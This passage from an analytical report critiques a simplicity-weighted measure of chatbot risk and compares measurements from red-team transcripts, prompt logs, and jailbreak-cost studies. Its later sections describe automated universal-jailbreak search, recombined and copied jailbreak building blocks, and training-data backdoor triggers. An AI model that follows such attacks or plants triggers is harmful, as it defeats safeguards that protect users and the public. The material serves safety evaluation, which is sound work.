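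The totals also depend on how much testing each model received, because every newly discovered failure adds to the sum and makes the model look riskier. Differences in the amount of testing can't explain why the untrained model comes out worst, since it has the smallest sample of the four, with 1,762 conversations in the two groups combined. But they could affect the other comparisons, since the context distillation sample has 7,596. Testers also chose their own prompts for each model. Sending the same prompts to all four would show whether a model with a low total resisted the simplest attacks or was never tested on them.

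Unlike the Universal Risk Function, the totals also treat every harmful conversation as equally serious. The simplest failures are a sexually explicit reply, a hostile remark about a group of people, links to pornographic sites, and advice on keeping a body part in a freezer. Most people would consider these less serious than working instructions for a bomb. A harm score that reflected this would reduce the contribution of the simplest failures and could change the ranking.

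### Whether the simplest failure dominates

Burden and colleagues argue that the simplest failure dominates the sum because 2^(−complexity) falls exponentially. In the recorded conversations, this is roughly true for three of the models. For context distillation, the other failures together weigh 3.3 times as much as the simplest. Even there, replacing the sum with its largest term lowers the result by a factor of only 4.3, or about two bits. The totals for different models are at least six bits apart.

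The argument overlooks the number of failures at each level of complexity. Let N(k) be the number of failures with a complexity of k bits. Together they contribute

N(k) · 2^(−k)

The weight of each failure halves with every extra bit, but the number of possible inputs can nearly double. Suppose there is one failure at the lowest level, and the number of failures at level k, N(k), then grows by a factor of 2^0.9 (about 1.87) per bit. Each level contributes 93% as much as the one before it, and the whole sum is about 15 times the weight of the simplest failure. If N(k) doubled with every bit over some range, all the levels in that range would contribute equally.

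Failures often occur in large groups of related inputs, which makes this kind of growth likely. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to every message that begins with a certain phrase. If the weights come from a language model, the total weight of these messages is the probability that a message begins with the phrase. If the language model gives a 10% chance that the message ends right after the phrase, the phrase alone has 10% of the total weight and the longer messages have the other 90%.

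A set of transcripts can't show such growth, because it contains too few complex failures. At most 6,210 of the harmful conversations with the context-distillation model can be 20 or more bits above the simplest. Each of those would have at most 2^-20 of the simplest one's weight, less than a millionth, so even 6,210 of them would together have only about 0.6% of its weight. The true number of failures at those levels could be in the billions or far higher, so the simplest failures seem to dominate partly because the sample is small.

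With language-model weights, a level's contribution can even rise with complexity. A 20-token message that averages 5 bits per token has a complexity of about 100 bits and a weight of about 2^(−100). But there can be nearly 2^100 such messages, so their combined weight can be close to that of all 20-token messages. If 20-token messages make up a tenth of what the language model would write as a user, and the chatbot fails on one in a thousand of them, these failures contribute about 10^(−4) to the sum. By comparison, the simplest recorded failure of the untrained model contributes 7 × 10^(−14).

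### A language model in the user's place

Once the weights come from a language model, nobody needs to add up known failures at all. If Q(x) is the probability that the language model writes input x, its estimated complexity is −log Q(x), and 2 to the power of minus that complexity is simply Q(x). The universal-risk sum becomes

Σ 2^(−complexity of x) · h(x) = Σ Q(x) · h(x)

This is the average harm score when the language model writes the user's turns. The probability that the two models would produce a given conversation is the probability of the user's turns times the probability of the chatbot's replies. A developer can therefore have LLaMA-2 write the user's side and the chatbot reply, then score the conversations and take the average. Burden and colleagues don't make this connection, but it follows from their choice of estimate.

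Suppose a developer runs 100,000 simulated conversations and finds ten complete failures. The estimated risk is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. Burden and colleagues' total for the untrained model is 1.15 × 10^(−13), nearly a billion times lower. If that total were close to the full sum, a simulated user would meet a clearly harmful reply only once in about nine trillion conversations, which is hard to believe of a model without safety training.

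The reported totals are lower limits on the risk, and the true risk is probably many orders of magnitude higher because the transcripts cover almost none of the conversations that LLaMA-2 could write. A higher risk would weaken the guarantee for real users. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the guarantee would be useful only if the users could be described in at most 13 bits, rather than 43.

The identity holds exactly only if the language model also assigns a probability to the end of each turn and of the conversation. Burden and colleagues' formula includes only the tokens of the turn itself. Without an end marker, the result is the probability that a turn begins with those tokens, so a long message also counts towards the weight of every shorter text it begins with. The weights of all possible single messages then add up to the average message length in tokens, so if messages averaged 50 tokens,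 the total would be 50 instead of 1.

Many systems discard unlikely tokens when they generate text, which would give most cipher-like inputs a weight of zero. The developer has to sample from the model's full distribution to match the log-probabilities. The text that introduces the conversation, such as a label for the user's turns, also affects what the model writes, so the developer should publish it with the result.

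A risk estimate from simulation is narrower than universal risk was meant to be, because it applies only to users who write like the chosen language model. The statistics are the same as for any stated distribution, such as the one Wang and colleagues use. If no failures appear, the developer can state an upper limit on the risk or use the methods for rare outputs and extrapolation described earlier. Adding up known failures is still useful for deciding which to repair first.

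### Levin complexity and the cost of thinking

Levin complexity accounts for the time someone spends looking for an input, which zlib and LLaMA-2's probabilities do not, because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. This formula comes from a search method that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the computing time, where |p| is its length in bits. A program that needs τ steps will finish by the time the whole search has taken about 2^(|p|) · τ steps. The logarithm of that number is |p| + log τ, so Levin complexity measures search effort on a logarithmic scale. For example, finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps in total.

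Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the risk proposal with two others, has since adapted this measure to language models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) treats the prompt as a program and the language model as the machine that runs it. The complexity of a text is the lowest value, over all prompts that produce it, of the prompt's length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses, including its reasoning. The length in bits is calculated from a language model's probabilities. A prompt such as "write this word ten thousand times" could give a long text low complexity, provided that the model follows the instruction exactly.

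Hernández-Orallo uses the measure to set sequence-continuation puzzles. He estimated the difficulty of each puzzle with reference models of about 14 billion parameters, then gave the puzzles to twelve other models. The rank correlation between complexity and success was −0.79, which suggests that complexity relative to one model can predict effort for others. However, he did not test attacks on chatbots. Finding the prompt that minimizes the measure is also intractable, so he has a language model search for good candidates, and his estimates may still be too high. His claim that the weights of all prompts add up to at most 1 holds only if every prompt has an end marker.

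Pass proposes a measure that is easier to estimate. Many recent models produce a long stretch of reasoning, or "thinking", before they answer. Suppose such a model starts with some context y and has to write a particular text z. Pass lets it think, stops it after t tokens and calculates the probability g(t) that it would now write z. If κ(t) is the cost of one such attempt in tokens, the complexity for that line of thought is the minimum over t of

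−log g(t) + log κ(t)

Because thinking is partly random, Pass repeats this for many lines of thought and takes the median, which he calls pKt.

Suppose a model has a 2^(−30) chance of writing z without thinking, and each attempt takes 64 tokens. The sum is 30 + 6 = 36 bits. Suppose also that after about a thousand tokens of thinking, the chance rises to 2^(−8), and each attempt takes 1,024 tokens in total. The sum is then 8 + 10 = 18 bits. If thinking longer would only raise the sum, the complexity of z is 18 bits.

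This number has a concrete meaning. If each attempt succeeds with probability g, the average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/g. At κ tokens per attempt, the expected cost is κ/g tokens, and its logarithm is −log g + log κ, the quantity that Pass minimises. Taking the median before or after the logarithm makes no difference, because the logarithm keeps the order of the costs. Therefore

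2^pKt = median token cost of reproducing z

The example requires 2^18 tokens, or about 262,000, assuming that each attempt reuses the same line of thought and varies only the final output.

To measure how much a human's prompt contributes to a valuable result, such as a proof, Pass defines the prompt's value as the reduction in pKt that it brings. A prompt with a value of 10 bits reduces the computation needed to produce the result by a factor of about a thousand. In a small experiment, he gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the correct first step of each of twelve school mathematics problems. The step had a consistently positive value for six of them. For five of those six, it helped only when the model could think, and made the correct answer less likely when the model had to answer at once. An estimate that ignored thinking would therefore have counted the step as harmful for those five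 problems.

Pass's measure applies to attacks on chatbots, which he doesn't discuss, if the reference model acts as the attacker. Let the context y describe the attacker's goal and the conversation so far, and let z be an input that triggers a failure. Then 2^pKt is the typical number of tokens the attacker model would need to generate to produce exactly z. The shifted-letter request would be less complex by this measure, because the attacker could choose the encoding while thinking and then write the request in it. Weights of 2^(−pKt) would reflect the attacker's effort better than LLaMA-2's probabilities do, although the definition doesn't guarantee that they sum to 1.

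However, an attacker rarely needs one exact input. Adding random characters to a jailbreak would raise its pKt by hundreds of bits without making an attack any harder. Pass has a version for cases where a program can check whether a result is acceptable. For triggering inputs, the program would send a candidate to the chatbot and have the judge score the reply. The measure is then the logarithm of the median number of tokens used until the attacker model finds any input that works, and the count should include the calls to the chatbot and the judge. A safety measure that raised the median from a million tokens to a billion would add about 10 bits. If a published jailbreak brought the median back down to a million, it would be worth about 10 bits to attackers.

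In *Prompting Complexity*, Cosma (2026) treats the chatbot as the machine and looks for the shortest plausible prompt that produces a given text or any output that meets a specification. If the specification describes harmful output, this measure is close to Burden and colleagues' minimum conversational length, restricted to a single prompt of readable text. Finding the exact minimum requires trying every plausible prompt. Cosma also notes that no invariance theorem connects the results for different models, so a text may have a short prompt on one model and no plausible prompt on another.

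Estimating Pass's median takes far fewer runs. With 200 independent lines of thought, the estimate has at least a 96% chance of lying between the true 40th and 60th percentiles. For an exact text z, this holds however improbable z is, because the probabilities come directly from the model. The version that accepts any working input is more demanding, because the attacker model has to find one. If fewer than half of the runs succeed, the median is infinite, even if some attackers get through.

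The median is also a questionable choice for security. Pass prefers the median because it ignores the one thought in a billion that happens to hit on the decisive idea, but someone defending a chatbot has to worry about lucky attackers. Suppose the median run needs a billion tokens to find a failure, while one run in a thousand finds one within the first thousand tokens. An attacker who restarts every thousand tokens will succeed after about a million tokens on average, a thousandth of the median.

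Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto use a measure that covers this case. For every possible budget, they divide the budget by the probability of success within it, and take the lowest result. Pass shows that his measure gives the same answer if he considers every percentile instead of only the median and adds a penalty for relying on rare luck. But estimating this full measure may require exponentially many runs, because the best strategy may depend on successes too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. As a compromise, he suggests using a fixed set of percentiles, such as the luckiest half, quarter and eighth of runs, though the result can be arbitrarily far from the full measure.

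## Whether ordinary users' inputs follow simplicity

Even an exact value of K(x) would not show how often people send x. Burden and colleagues assume that an input's frequency is proportional to 2^(−K(x)). As shown earlier, this assumption fails for some simple inputs that people almost never type, but it could still fit the inputs that people do send.

### Agreement that any population would show

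Any computable distribution of inputs partly fits the simplicity weighting. Let P be a computable distribution that describes what users send. By dominance, K(x) is at most log(1/P(x)) + K(P) bits, plus a constant. The bound from Gács in the background section implies that fewer than one in a thousand inputs drawn from P have a complexity more than ten bits below log(1/P(x)). Almost every input that users send therefore has a probability within a factor of about 2^(K(P)) of 2^(−K(x)).

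In *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, Gao, Li and Vitányi call an input "typical" for P if its probability is close to 2^(−K(x)) in this sense. For example, the string of a hundred 1s from the background section is not typical for a fair coin.

This agreement is not evidence that people prefer simple inputs. If users typed 20 random keyboard characters every time, each string would have a probability of about 2^(−131), and all but one in a thousand would have a complexity of at least 121 bits. None would have a complexity much above 131 bits, since a short program can store the characters and print them. The formula would fit nearly every message, even though these users have no preference for simplicity.

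A program that computes the distribution of real users' inputs may need billions of bits. The theorem's margin, K(P), would then exceed the complexity of any message they could send, so complex inputs could be as common as simple ones without contradicting the theorem.

### The slope test

The claim becomes testable once someone fixes a reference machine without fitting it to the users. A researcher can then count how often each input x appears in a log, estimate its complexity on that machine, and fit a straight line:

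log f(x) = a − b · K(x)

Here f(x) is the observed frequency. If frequency follows simplicity, b is 1, so the line has a slope of −1 and each extra bit halves the frequency. The intercept a absorbs the constant factor in the coding theorem. With a slope of −0.5, an input with 20 extra bits would be about a thousand times rarer, but its simplicity weight would be about a million times smaller.

The machine has to be independent of the users because fitting it to their inputs makes the test circular. If the complexities come from a language model that predicts users perfectly, K(x) equals log(1/f(x)) by construction, and the slope is −1 whatever the users type.

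A shallow slope is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because two features of real data move the fitted slope towards zero. First, a log overstates the probability of the very rare inputs it contains. An input that appears once in a million prompts has an observed frequency of about 2^(−20), even if its true probability is 2^(−200). Second, the complexity estimates contain random errors. If these vary as much as the true complexities do, the fitted slope is about half the real one.

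### Passwords, numbers and words

Dessalles and Sileno, in *Simplicity Bias in Human-generated Data*, propose that human minds tend to minimise complexity, which makes simpler items more frequent. They express this as complexity ≈ log(1/frequency), a slope of −1 for log frequency against complexity, and look for it in passwords, numbers and words.

For passwords, they wrote a program that describes strings with six operations, such as repeating a character or counting upwards. It describes 111111 as "repeat 1 six times", which takes 8.8 bits. The passwords below come from their table of 25, taken from a 2018 list of the year's 50 worst.

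| Password | Complexity in bits | Popularity rank |
|---|---|---|
| 333333 | 9.8 | 28 |
| 123456 | 10.4 | 1 |
| 121212 | 11.6 | 48 |
| abc123 | 18.2 | 11 |
| qwerty | 36.5 | 3 |
| qwertyuiop | 60.1 | 15 |

Dessalles and Sileno do not fit a slope to these figures, but if we assume that a password's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, the slope for all 25 passwords is roughly −0.008. Seven of them use words or keyboard patterns that the program can't recognise. Without those seven, the slope is about −0.14, still far from −1.

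The sample makes the relation look weaker than it is, because it contains only popular passwords. Dessalles and Sileno point out that the correlation would be obvious in a sample that included good passwords, which are complex and hardly ever used. But some passwords in the table depart far from the relation. According to the program's estimates, 333333 should be about 10^15 times as common as qwertyuiop, but it is less common.

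A machine with a built-in keyboard layout could describe qwertyuiop as "the top row of letters" in perhaps a dozen bits, but the machine would then be partly fitted to the users.

The hypothesis fits the data on numbers better. Dessalles and Sileno looked up the number of search results for each number from 0 to 2050. Among small numbers, the count falls in proportion to 1/N. Writing N takes about log N bits, so the logarithm of the count falls with the number of bits at the predicted slope of −1. Round numbers such as 1000 also appear much more often than their neighbours, as expected if people find them simpler.

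The details fit less well. Dessalles and Sileno try treating numbers as strings of digits, which makes 1111 and 1234 simpler than 1000. They also try treating round numbers as reference points for locating other numbers, which makes 500 and 1000 too simple. Numbers that look like recent years need a separate curve with a slope of −1.42, perhaps partly because the web has grown. The range from 0 to 2050 also covers only about 11 bits of complexity, while an average chatbot prompt has hundreds.

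For words, the main evidence is Zipf's law, the observation that the frequency of a word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank by frequency. Manin (2013), in *Zipf's law and L. Levin's probability distributions*, derives the law from two assumptions:

1. Ranking words by frequency gives about the same order as ranking them by complexity.
2. The frequency of each word is approximately its algorithmic probability.

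About 2^k words can have a complexity of up to k bits, so a k-bit word has a rank of about 2^k. By the second assumption, its frequency is about 2^(−k), or 1/rank. (The exact result contains an extra logarithmic factor, which Manin mostly disregards.)

Manin also predicts how often people use the names of numbers. Most large numbers n should appear with a frequency slightly below 1/n, with sharp peaks at very simple numbers such as a thousand, a million and a billion. He finds that published counts from several languages agree qualitatively, but he expects the exact frequencies to differ because culture affects which descriptions are short. He also has no doubt that many other examples of Zipf's law have causes unrelated to complexity.

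Manin's derivation can't serve as evidence about users, because its second assumption is the claim under test. Zipf's law is also compatible with no preference for simplicity. If English words swapped frequencies at random, the curve of frequency against rank would stay the same, but any link between frequency and complexity would disappear. Dessalles and Sileno's own derivation has a related weakness. They assume that the mind stores each word at an "address" whose length is log(1/frequency), and they use that length as the word's complexity, which in effect chooses the machine that defines complexity to match users' word frequencies.

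Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give more general evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables, and the labels compressed well enough to rule out, with extremely high confidence, that they were random. They also found that GPT-3 is exponentially more likely to generate number sequences with short formulas. Even untrained language models with random parameters were more likely to generate simple sequences.

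These results show that real data are much simpler than uniformly random data, but they don't determine how quickly an input's frequency falls as its complexity rises. Even if users wrote only highly compressible English, they could send a particular message that compresses to 300 bits no more often than a particular one that compresses to 360. Simplicity weights would make the first about 10^18 times as common.

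### Simple inputs that people rarely send

*Low Complexity, Low Probability Patterns and Consequences for Algorithmic Probability Applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) examines patterns from four sources: a very simple computing machine, economic time series from the World Bank, the shapes of folded RNA molecules, and random polynomial curves. In all four, complex patterns are rare, but simple patterns may be common or rare, so complexity gives only an upper limit on a pattern's probability. The slope of that limit depends on the source and is not always −1.

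In the economic data, a 1 stands for a value above the series average and a 0 for a value below it. Eight 0s followed by eight 1s were about a thousand times as common as a row of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although both patterns had the same estimated complexity. A series that grows steadily produces the first pattern, while the second requires one very low value among high ones.

Alaskandarani and Dingle also tested how well complexity predicts which of two patterns is more probable. They guessed the simpler one, or picked at random if the two were equally complex. When they drew pairs in proportion to the patterns' probabilities, 78% to 82% of their guesses were right, depending on the source. When every pattern was equally likely to be drawn, 63% to 80% were right. The 63%, for the simple computing machine, is probably the most accurate of these figures, because the samples from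 the other sources missed many rare patterns.

A developer with a list of failures is probably closer to the second situation. The model's weaknesses determine which inputs are on the list, and many of them may be ones that users hardly ever send. If so, the simpler of two failing inputs is less likely to be the more common one than the simpler of two messages drawn from a log.

Alaskandarani and Dingle explain simple but rare patterns by the limits of the processes that produce them. A universal machine fed with coin flips will run any short program with substantial probability, so its simple outputs can't be very rare. But most natural processes carry out only a narrow range of computations. The same is surely true of people writing prompts, who don't choose them by running random programs. Alaskandarani and Dingle also suggest looking for simple passwords that people rarely use, since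 a guesser who tried simpler passwords first would waste attempts on them. Similarly, a developer who relied on simplicity weights could waste effort on the repeated word in the invented example with three failures.

### Complex inputs that people often send

Chat logs contain many very simple inputs. In the WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, 3% of conversations consisted of a single message with only a greeting. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 conversations from 2024 on a site where users compare the answers of two models. Variations of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data.

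About 67% of conversations in the WildChat sample also have at most two user turns, but a single turn can contain an entire document. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask chatbots about security, found WildChat prompts of up to 700,000 characters. The longest were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests, and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text or code. At 1.8 bits per character, a 700,000-character prompt has a complexity of about 1.26 million bits. Coding agents add more long inputs when they send files and tool output to the model.

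Simplicity weights can make very long documents fairly common as a group, provided that each particular text is extremely rare. Long documents are therefore not in themselves evidence against these weights. A program can specify a length n in about log n + 2 log log n bits and then decode the next n bits as English text, so all the texts that take n bits to encode have a combined weight of at least about 1/(n log² n), up to a constant factor. These combined weights add up to about 0.05 for all lengths above 12,600 bits, or 7,000 characters, and to about 0.03 for all lengths above 1.26 million bits.

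Most prompts seem to be nearly unique. According to Arena, about 75% of prompts on a typical day did not resemble any prompt from an earlier day. The serious exceptions are complex texts that people or programs send repeatedly. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that one public collection of a million conversations contains the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times. At 1.8 bits per character, this 41-character prompt has a complexity of about 74 bits. If its frequency were 2^(−74), the expected number of copies in the collection would be about 5 × 10^(−17).

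The gaming template described earlier is an even clearer case. Despite its estimated 900 bits, the share of WildChat-4.8M conversations it opens is about twice the share of lone greetings in Sheahan and Carroll's sample.

Copying explains how such texts can be common. The first person to write a 900-bit prompt has to come up with all of it, but anyone else can paste it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes a long-lived example in WildChat, a way of writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney that went viral in 2023. Manin discusses the same effect in software, where a programmer can copy a function from a library using only its address, even though the function itself may be very complex. Likewise, a widely copied prompt has low complexity only on a machine that already contains it, as with the forum jailbreak described earlier.

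Short questions can also become popular for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Arena's users often ask how many r's there are in "strawberry". Versions of this question were among the most common prompts in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Most models answered it incorrectly at the time. The same question about "raspberry" would have nearly the same complexity on a fixed machine, but it wasn't known as a question that models got wrong.

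Researchers often remove repeated prompts before studying a log. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* discards any opening message that appears more than three times, along with messages that seem to come from templates, which reduces 777,000 English conversations to 295,000. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses WildChat to test models' explanations of their behaviour, keeps at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. These steps suit the studies' purposes, but they erase the differences in frequency that the slope test is supposed to measure.

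Whether to remove the repeated prompts depends on who counts as an ordinary user. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* treats repeated prompts as probable automation and excludes them. *A paradox of AI fluency* argues that its two largest groups of repeated prompts represent real patterns of use that an AI service is likely to face. For a risk estimate, keeping them seems more sensible, because a harmful reply to an automated prompt can still reach people.

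Even without the repeats, different services attract different users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat contains an unusually large share of highly active, proficient users. At the end of the study period, simple factual questions still made up about half of the tasks on Bing Copilot, but only 17% in WildChat. Copilot users' messages also became more complex over six months, and their average sentence grew to about 1.5 times its original length. In WildChat, sentences became slightly shorter. A slope measured on one service may therefore not apply to another, or to the same service a year later.

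### A calibration check on a four-word prompt

A single phrase can show whether complexity estimates realistically predict frequency. If the frequency of "Talk dirty to me", the 43.7-bit failure described earlier, were 2^(−43.7), the phrase would appear once in about 1.4 × 10^13 prompts. A large service receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day would see it about once every 16 years.

That is hard to believe of a stock English phrase that any user might try on a chatbot. If one prompt in a billion consisted of these four words, the service would receive them two or three times a day. The complexity estimate would then understate the phrase's frequency by a factor of about 14,000, or 14 bits.

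Counting how often the phrase appears in a public log could settle the matter. If its frequency were 2^(−43.7), the phrase would have only about a one-in-three-million chance of appearing at all in a log of five million prompts, so even one exact match would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. The log would have to include sexual conversations, but both *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* and *A paradox of AI fluency* exclude conversations that WildChat labels as toxic. Because nearly every message in a log has a tiny probability, a fair test also needs a phrase chosen before anyone looks at the log. This rules out the red-team transcripts, since Burden and colleagues found the phrase in them.

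If every complexity estimate were 14 bits too high, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of failures would not change. But the repeated prompts suggest that the errors differ by hundreds of bits. At 1.8 bits per character, the estimate for the prompt about the single dot is about 64 bits higher than its observed frequency implies, and the estimate for the gaming template is almost 900 bits higher. A single correction factor therefore cannot convert the weights into frequencies.

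## Whether attackers use simple inputs

Ordinary users have little reason to make their messages complicated, but attackers may have to if simple attacks no longer work. Two studies of attack complexity seem to conflict. Burden and colleagues found that harmful conversations were more complex than harmless ones, while Creo and colleagues found almost no difference in complexity between jailbreaks and normal conversations.

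### Two measurements of attack complexity

Burden and colleagues analysed red-team transcripts and found that harmful conversations had a slightly higher median complexity than harmless ones. More of the harmful conversations were also extremely complex, but the two groups overlapped considerably. For each type of model, the researchers trained a classifier that used a conversation's length and complexity to predict whether it was harmful.

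The table shows two measures of the classifier's performance. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so guessing yields 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the classifier's predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The last column gives the Brier score for always predicting the overall share of harmful conversations.

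| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score without length or complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.818 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Context distillation | 0.737 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.622 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.455 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The classifier worked well for the model without safety training. For the last two models, its probabilities were slightly less accurate than the constant prediction. The rejection-sampling model had only 22 harmful conversations, too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.455 from guessing.

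Creo and colleagues combined six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations and analysed a sample of 103,981. The collections include general chat logs and conversations from two red-teaming contests at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations on 12 measures, including word count, vocabulary, readability, compressibility and how well a small language model could predict the text.

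They report differences as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016, where 0 means neither group tends to score higher. For a single measure, an AUROC of A corresponds to a delta of 2A − 1, so an AUROC of 0.818 would be a delta of 0.64.

Differences in opposite directions can cancel out to give an average near zero. Successful jailbreaks were longer than normal conversations (delta 0.20) but scored lower on vocabulary variety (−0.18) and a compression measure (−0.16). But these were the only three of the 36 comparisons with a delta beyond ±0.15, so the individual differences were small too.

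### Whether length explains the disagreement

Burden and colleagues add up the bits in a user's turns, so their totals mostly reflect length. Creo and colleagues calculate their measures separately for each turn, and many of these measures, such as compressibility, describe a text's style more than its size. Suppose an ordinary user sends one message of 50 bits and an attacker sends ten messages of 50 bits each. Each message is equally complex, but the conversations total 50 and 500 bits, so their simplicity weights differ by a factor of about 10^135.

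Length therefore likely explains much of the disagreement. In the second study, jailbreaks differed from normal conversations most in length. In the first, harmful and harmless conversations also differed more in length than in complexity. Burden and colleagues fitted power laws to both quantities. In these fits, doubling the length makes a harmless conversation about 14,000 times rarer but a harmful one only 37 times rarer. Doubling the complexity makes a harmless conversation 33 times rarer and a harmful one 25 times rarer. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the fits are rough because the data cover a narrow range.

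Neither study reports whether harmful conversations contain more bits than harmless ones of the same length. The classifier can't answer this, because it uses length and complexity together. A direct test would compare the total bits of harmful and harmless conversations with similar numbers of words and turns.

The studies also differ in which groups they compare. All the conversations in the first study come from red-teamers, so its harmless group consists largely of failed attacks. Its results suggest that successful attacks are longer than failed ones, but not that attacks are longer than ordinary conversations. Success may also cause the extra length, if red-teamers continue when the model starts to cooperate and give up when it refuses.

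The second study does include ordinary users, but it identifies jailbreaks crudely. A conversation counts as a successful jailbreak if an automatic toxicity score exceeds 0.5 for both the user and the model, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's score does, and as normal otherwise. Trading insults with a chatbot therefore counts as a successful jailbreak. A polite conversation that produces instructions for a weapon would probably count as normal, as would the film-scene request for a bomb described earlier. Careful attackers avoid openly hostile language, so the method is likely to miss the most elaborate attacks.

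The setting can matter more than whether the user is an attacker. The two DEF CON contests differed more than any other pair of collections that Creo and colleagues compared, with a delta of −0.45 for length, even though both contests drew on the same community.

A small delta can also hide a large difference in weight, because it measures how often one group scores higher, not by how much. Twenty extra words of English add about 216 bits at the rate assumed earlier, reducing an input's weight by a factor of 10^65. Even if attackers' inputs were only slightly longer than other people's, simplicity weighting could give them a probability near zero.

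### Searched, copied and secret inputs

An attacker can use a program to search for failures. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for attacking the best-defended systems. It generates universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. A search can produce text that looks random and so has a negligible simplicity weight, even though the text may have a very short description given the model and the search program (see the discussion of worst-case testing).

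*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how researchers at the organisation FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into basic building blocks and wrote software that recombined them automatically. They tested four leading models with several hundred thousand prompts. Given the software, about 20 bits would be enough to identify any one of these prompts, however long it was.

Copying takes even less work. Some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find them there in about fifteen minutes. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple public techniques.

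Copying also weakens the main conclusion that Creo and colleagues draw from their data. They argue that the limits of human ingenuity keep jailbreaks from becoming more complex, but people can paste attacks they couldn't have invented. The researchers themselves warn that ordinary users could copy sophisticated attacks that academics publish.

A secret trigger is harder still to account for. Suppose someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever it sees a particular string of 20 random characters. The trigger has a complexity of about 131 bits, so its algorithmic probability is around 10^(−40), but the person who planted it can send it every time, which makes the expected risk 1. AISI reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests such attacks may be easier than previously believed.

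The universal-risk guarantee still holds for this attacker, but it is useless because the dominance constant, about 2^131, cancels the trigger's tiny weight.

### Weighting failures by the cost of finding them

One possible fix is to weight each failure by how much effort an attacker needs to find it, given what the attacker knows and can compute. A published jailbreak then takes a few minutes to find, an input found by search takes the computing time of the search, and a trigger takes almost no effort for the person who planted it. Levin complexity and Pass's token cost, described earlier, are formal versions of this idea.

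Evaluators have begun to measure directly how much effort attacks take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An AISI expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known attack, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request tested. FAR.AI instead estimates how much money an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

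| System | Area of misuse | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model tested by AISI | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 | Every area tested | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several areas | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Several areas | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

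The results vary widely even for a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a test in which AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer would therefore need a separate figure for each kind of harm. General ability is a poor substitute for such tests. AISI found that scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition.

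Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is searching. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors for AISI's work on biological safeguards. It also turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. An outsider would have none of this help, and AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts.

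Whether a search finds a jailbreak depends greatly on who is searching, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. FAR.AI's software found no universal jailbreak for the model. But AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card (the published safety report on the model). OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI reported, which may be why FAR.AI found none later. Still, AI Frontiers describes a more recent jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. The $14,000 estimate applies to attackers who use FAR.AI's software, and a skilled person might succeed for less.

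As with Kolmogorov complexity, a successful search therefore gives an upper limit on the effort needed to find a failure, but an unsuccessful one gives no firm lower limit, because a better method may exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that its main figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

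An attacker with one specific goal doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and a narrower one may be easier to find. Claude Fable 5 is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but AI Frontiers reports that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to it days after its launch.

### From cost to risk

If finding a failure costs c, the natural counterpart of the weight 2^(−complexity) is 2^(−log₂ c), or 1/c. This weight is proportional to the number of attackers who can afford to find the failure only if that number halves whenever the cost doubles. In that case, raising the cost from $58 to $14,000 would reduce the number by a factor of about 240. But if half of all attackers had more than $14,000 to spend, the same increase would exclude at most the other half. Estimating expected harm from search costs therefore requires data on attackers'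 budgets.

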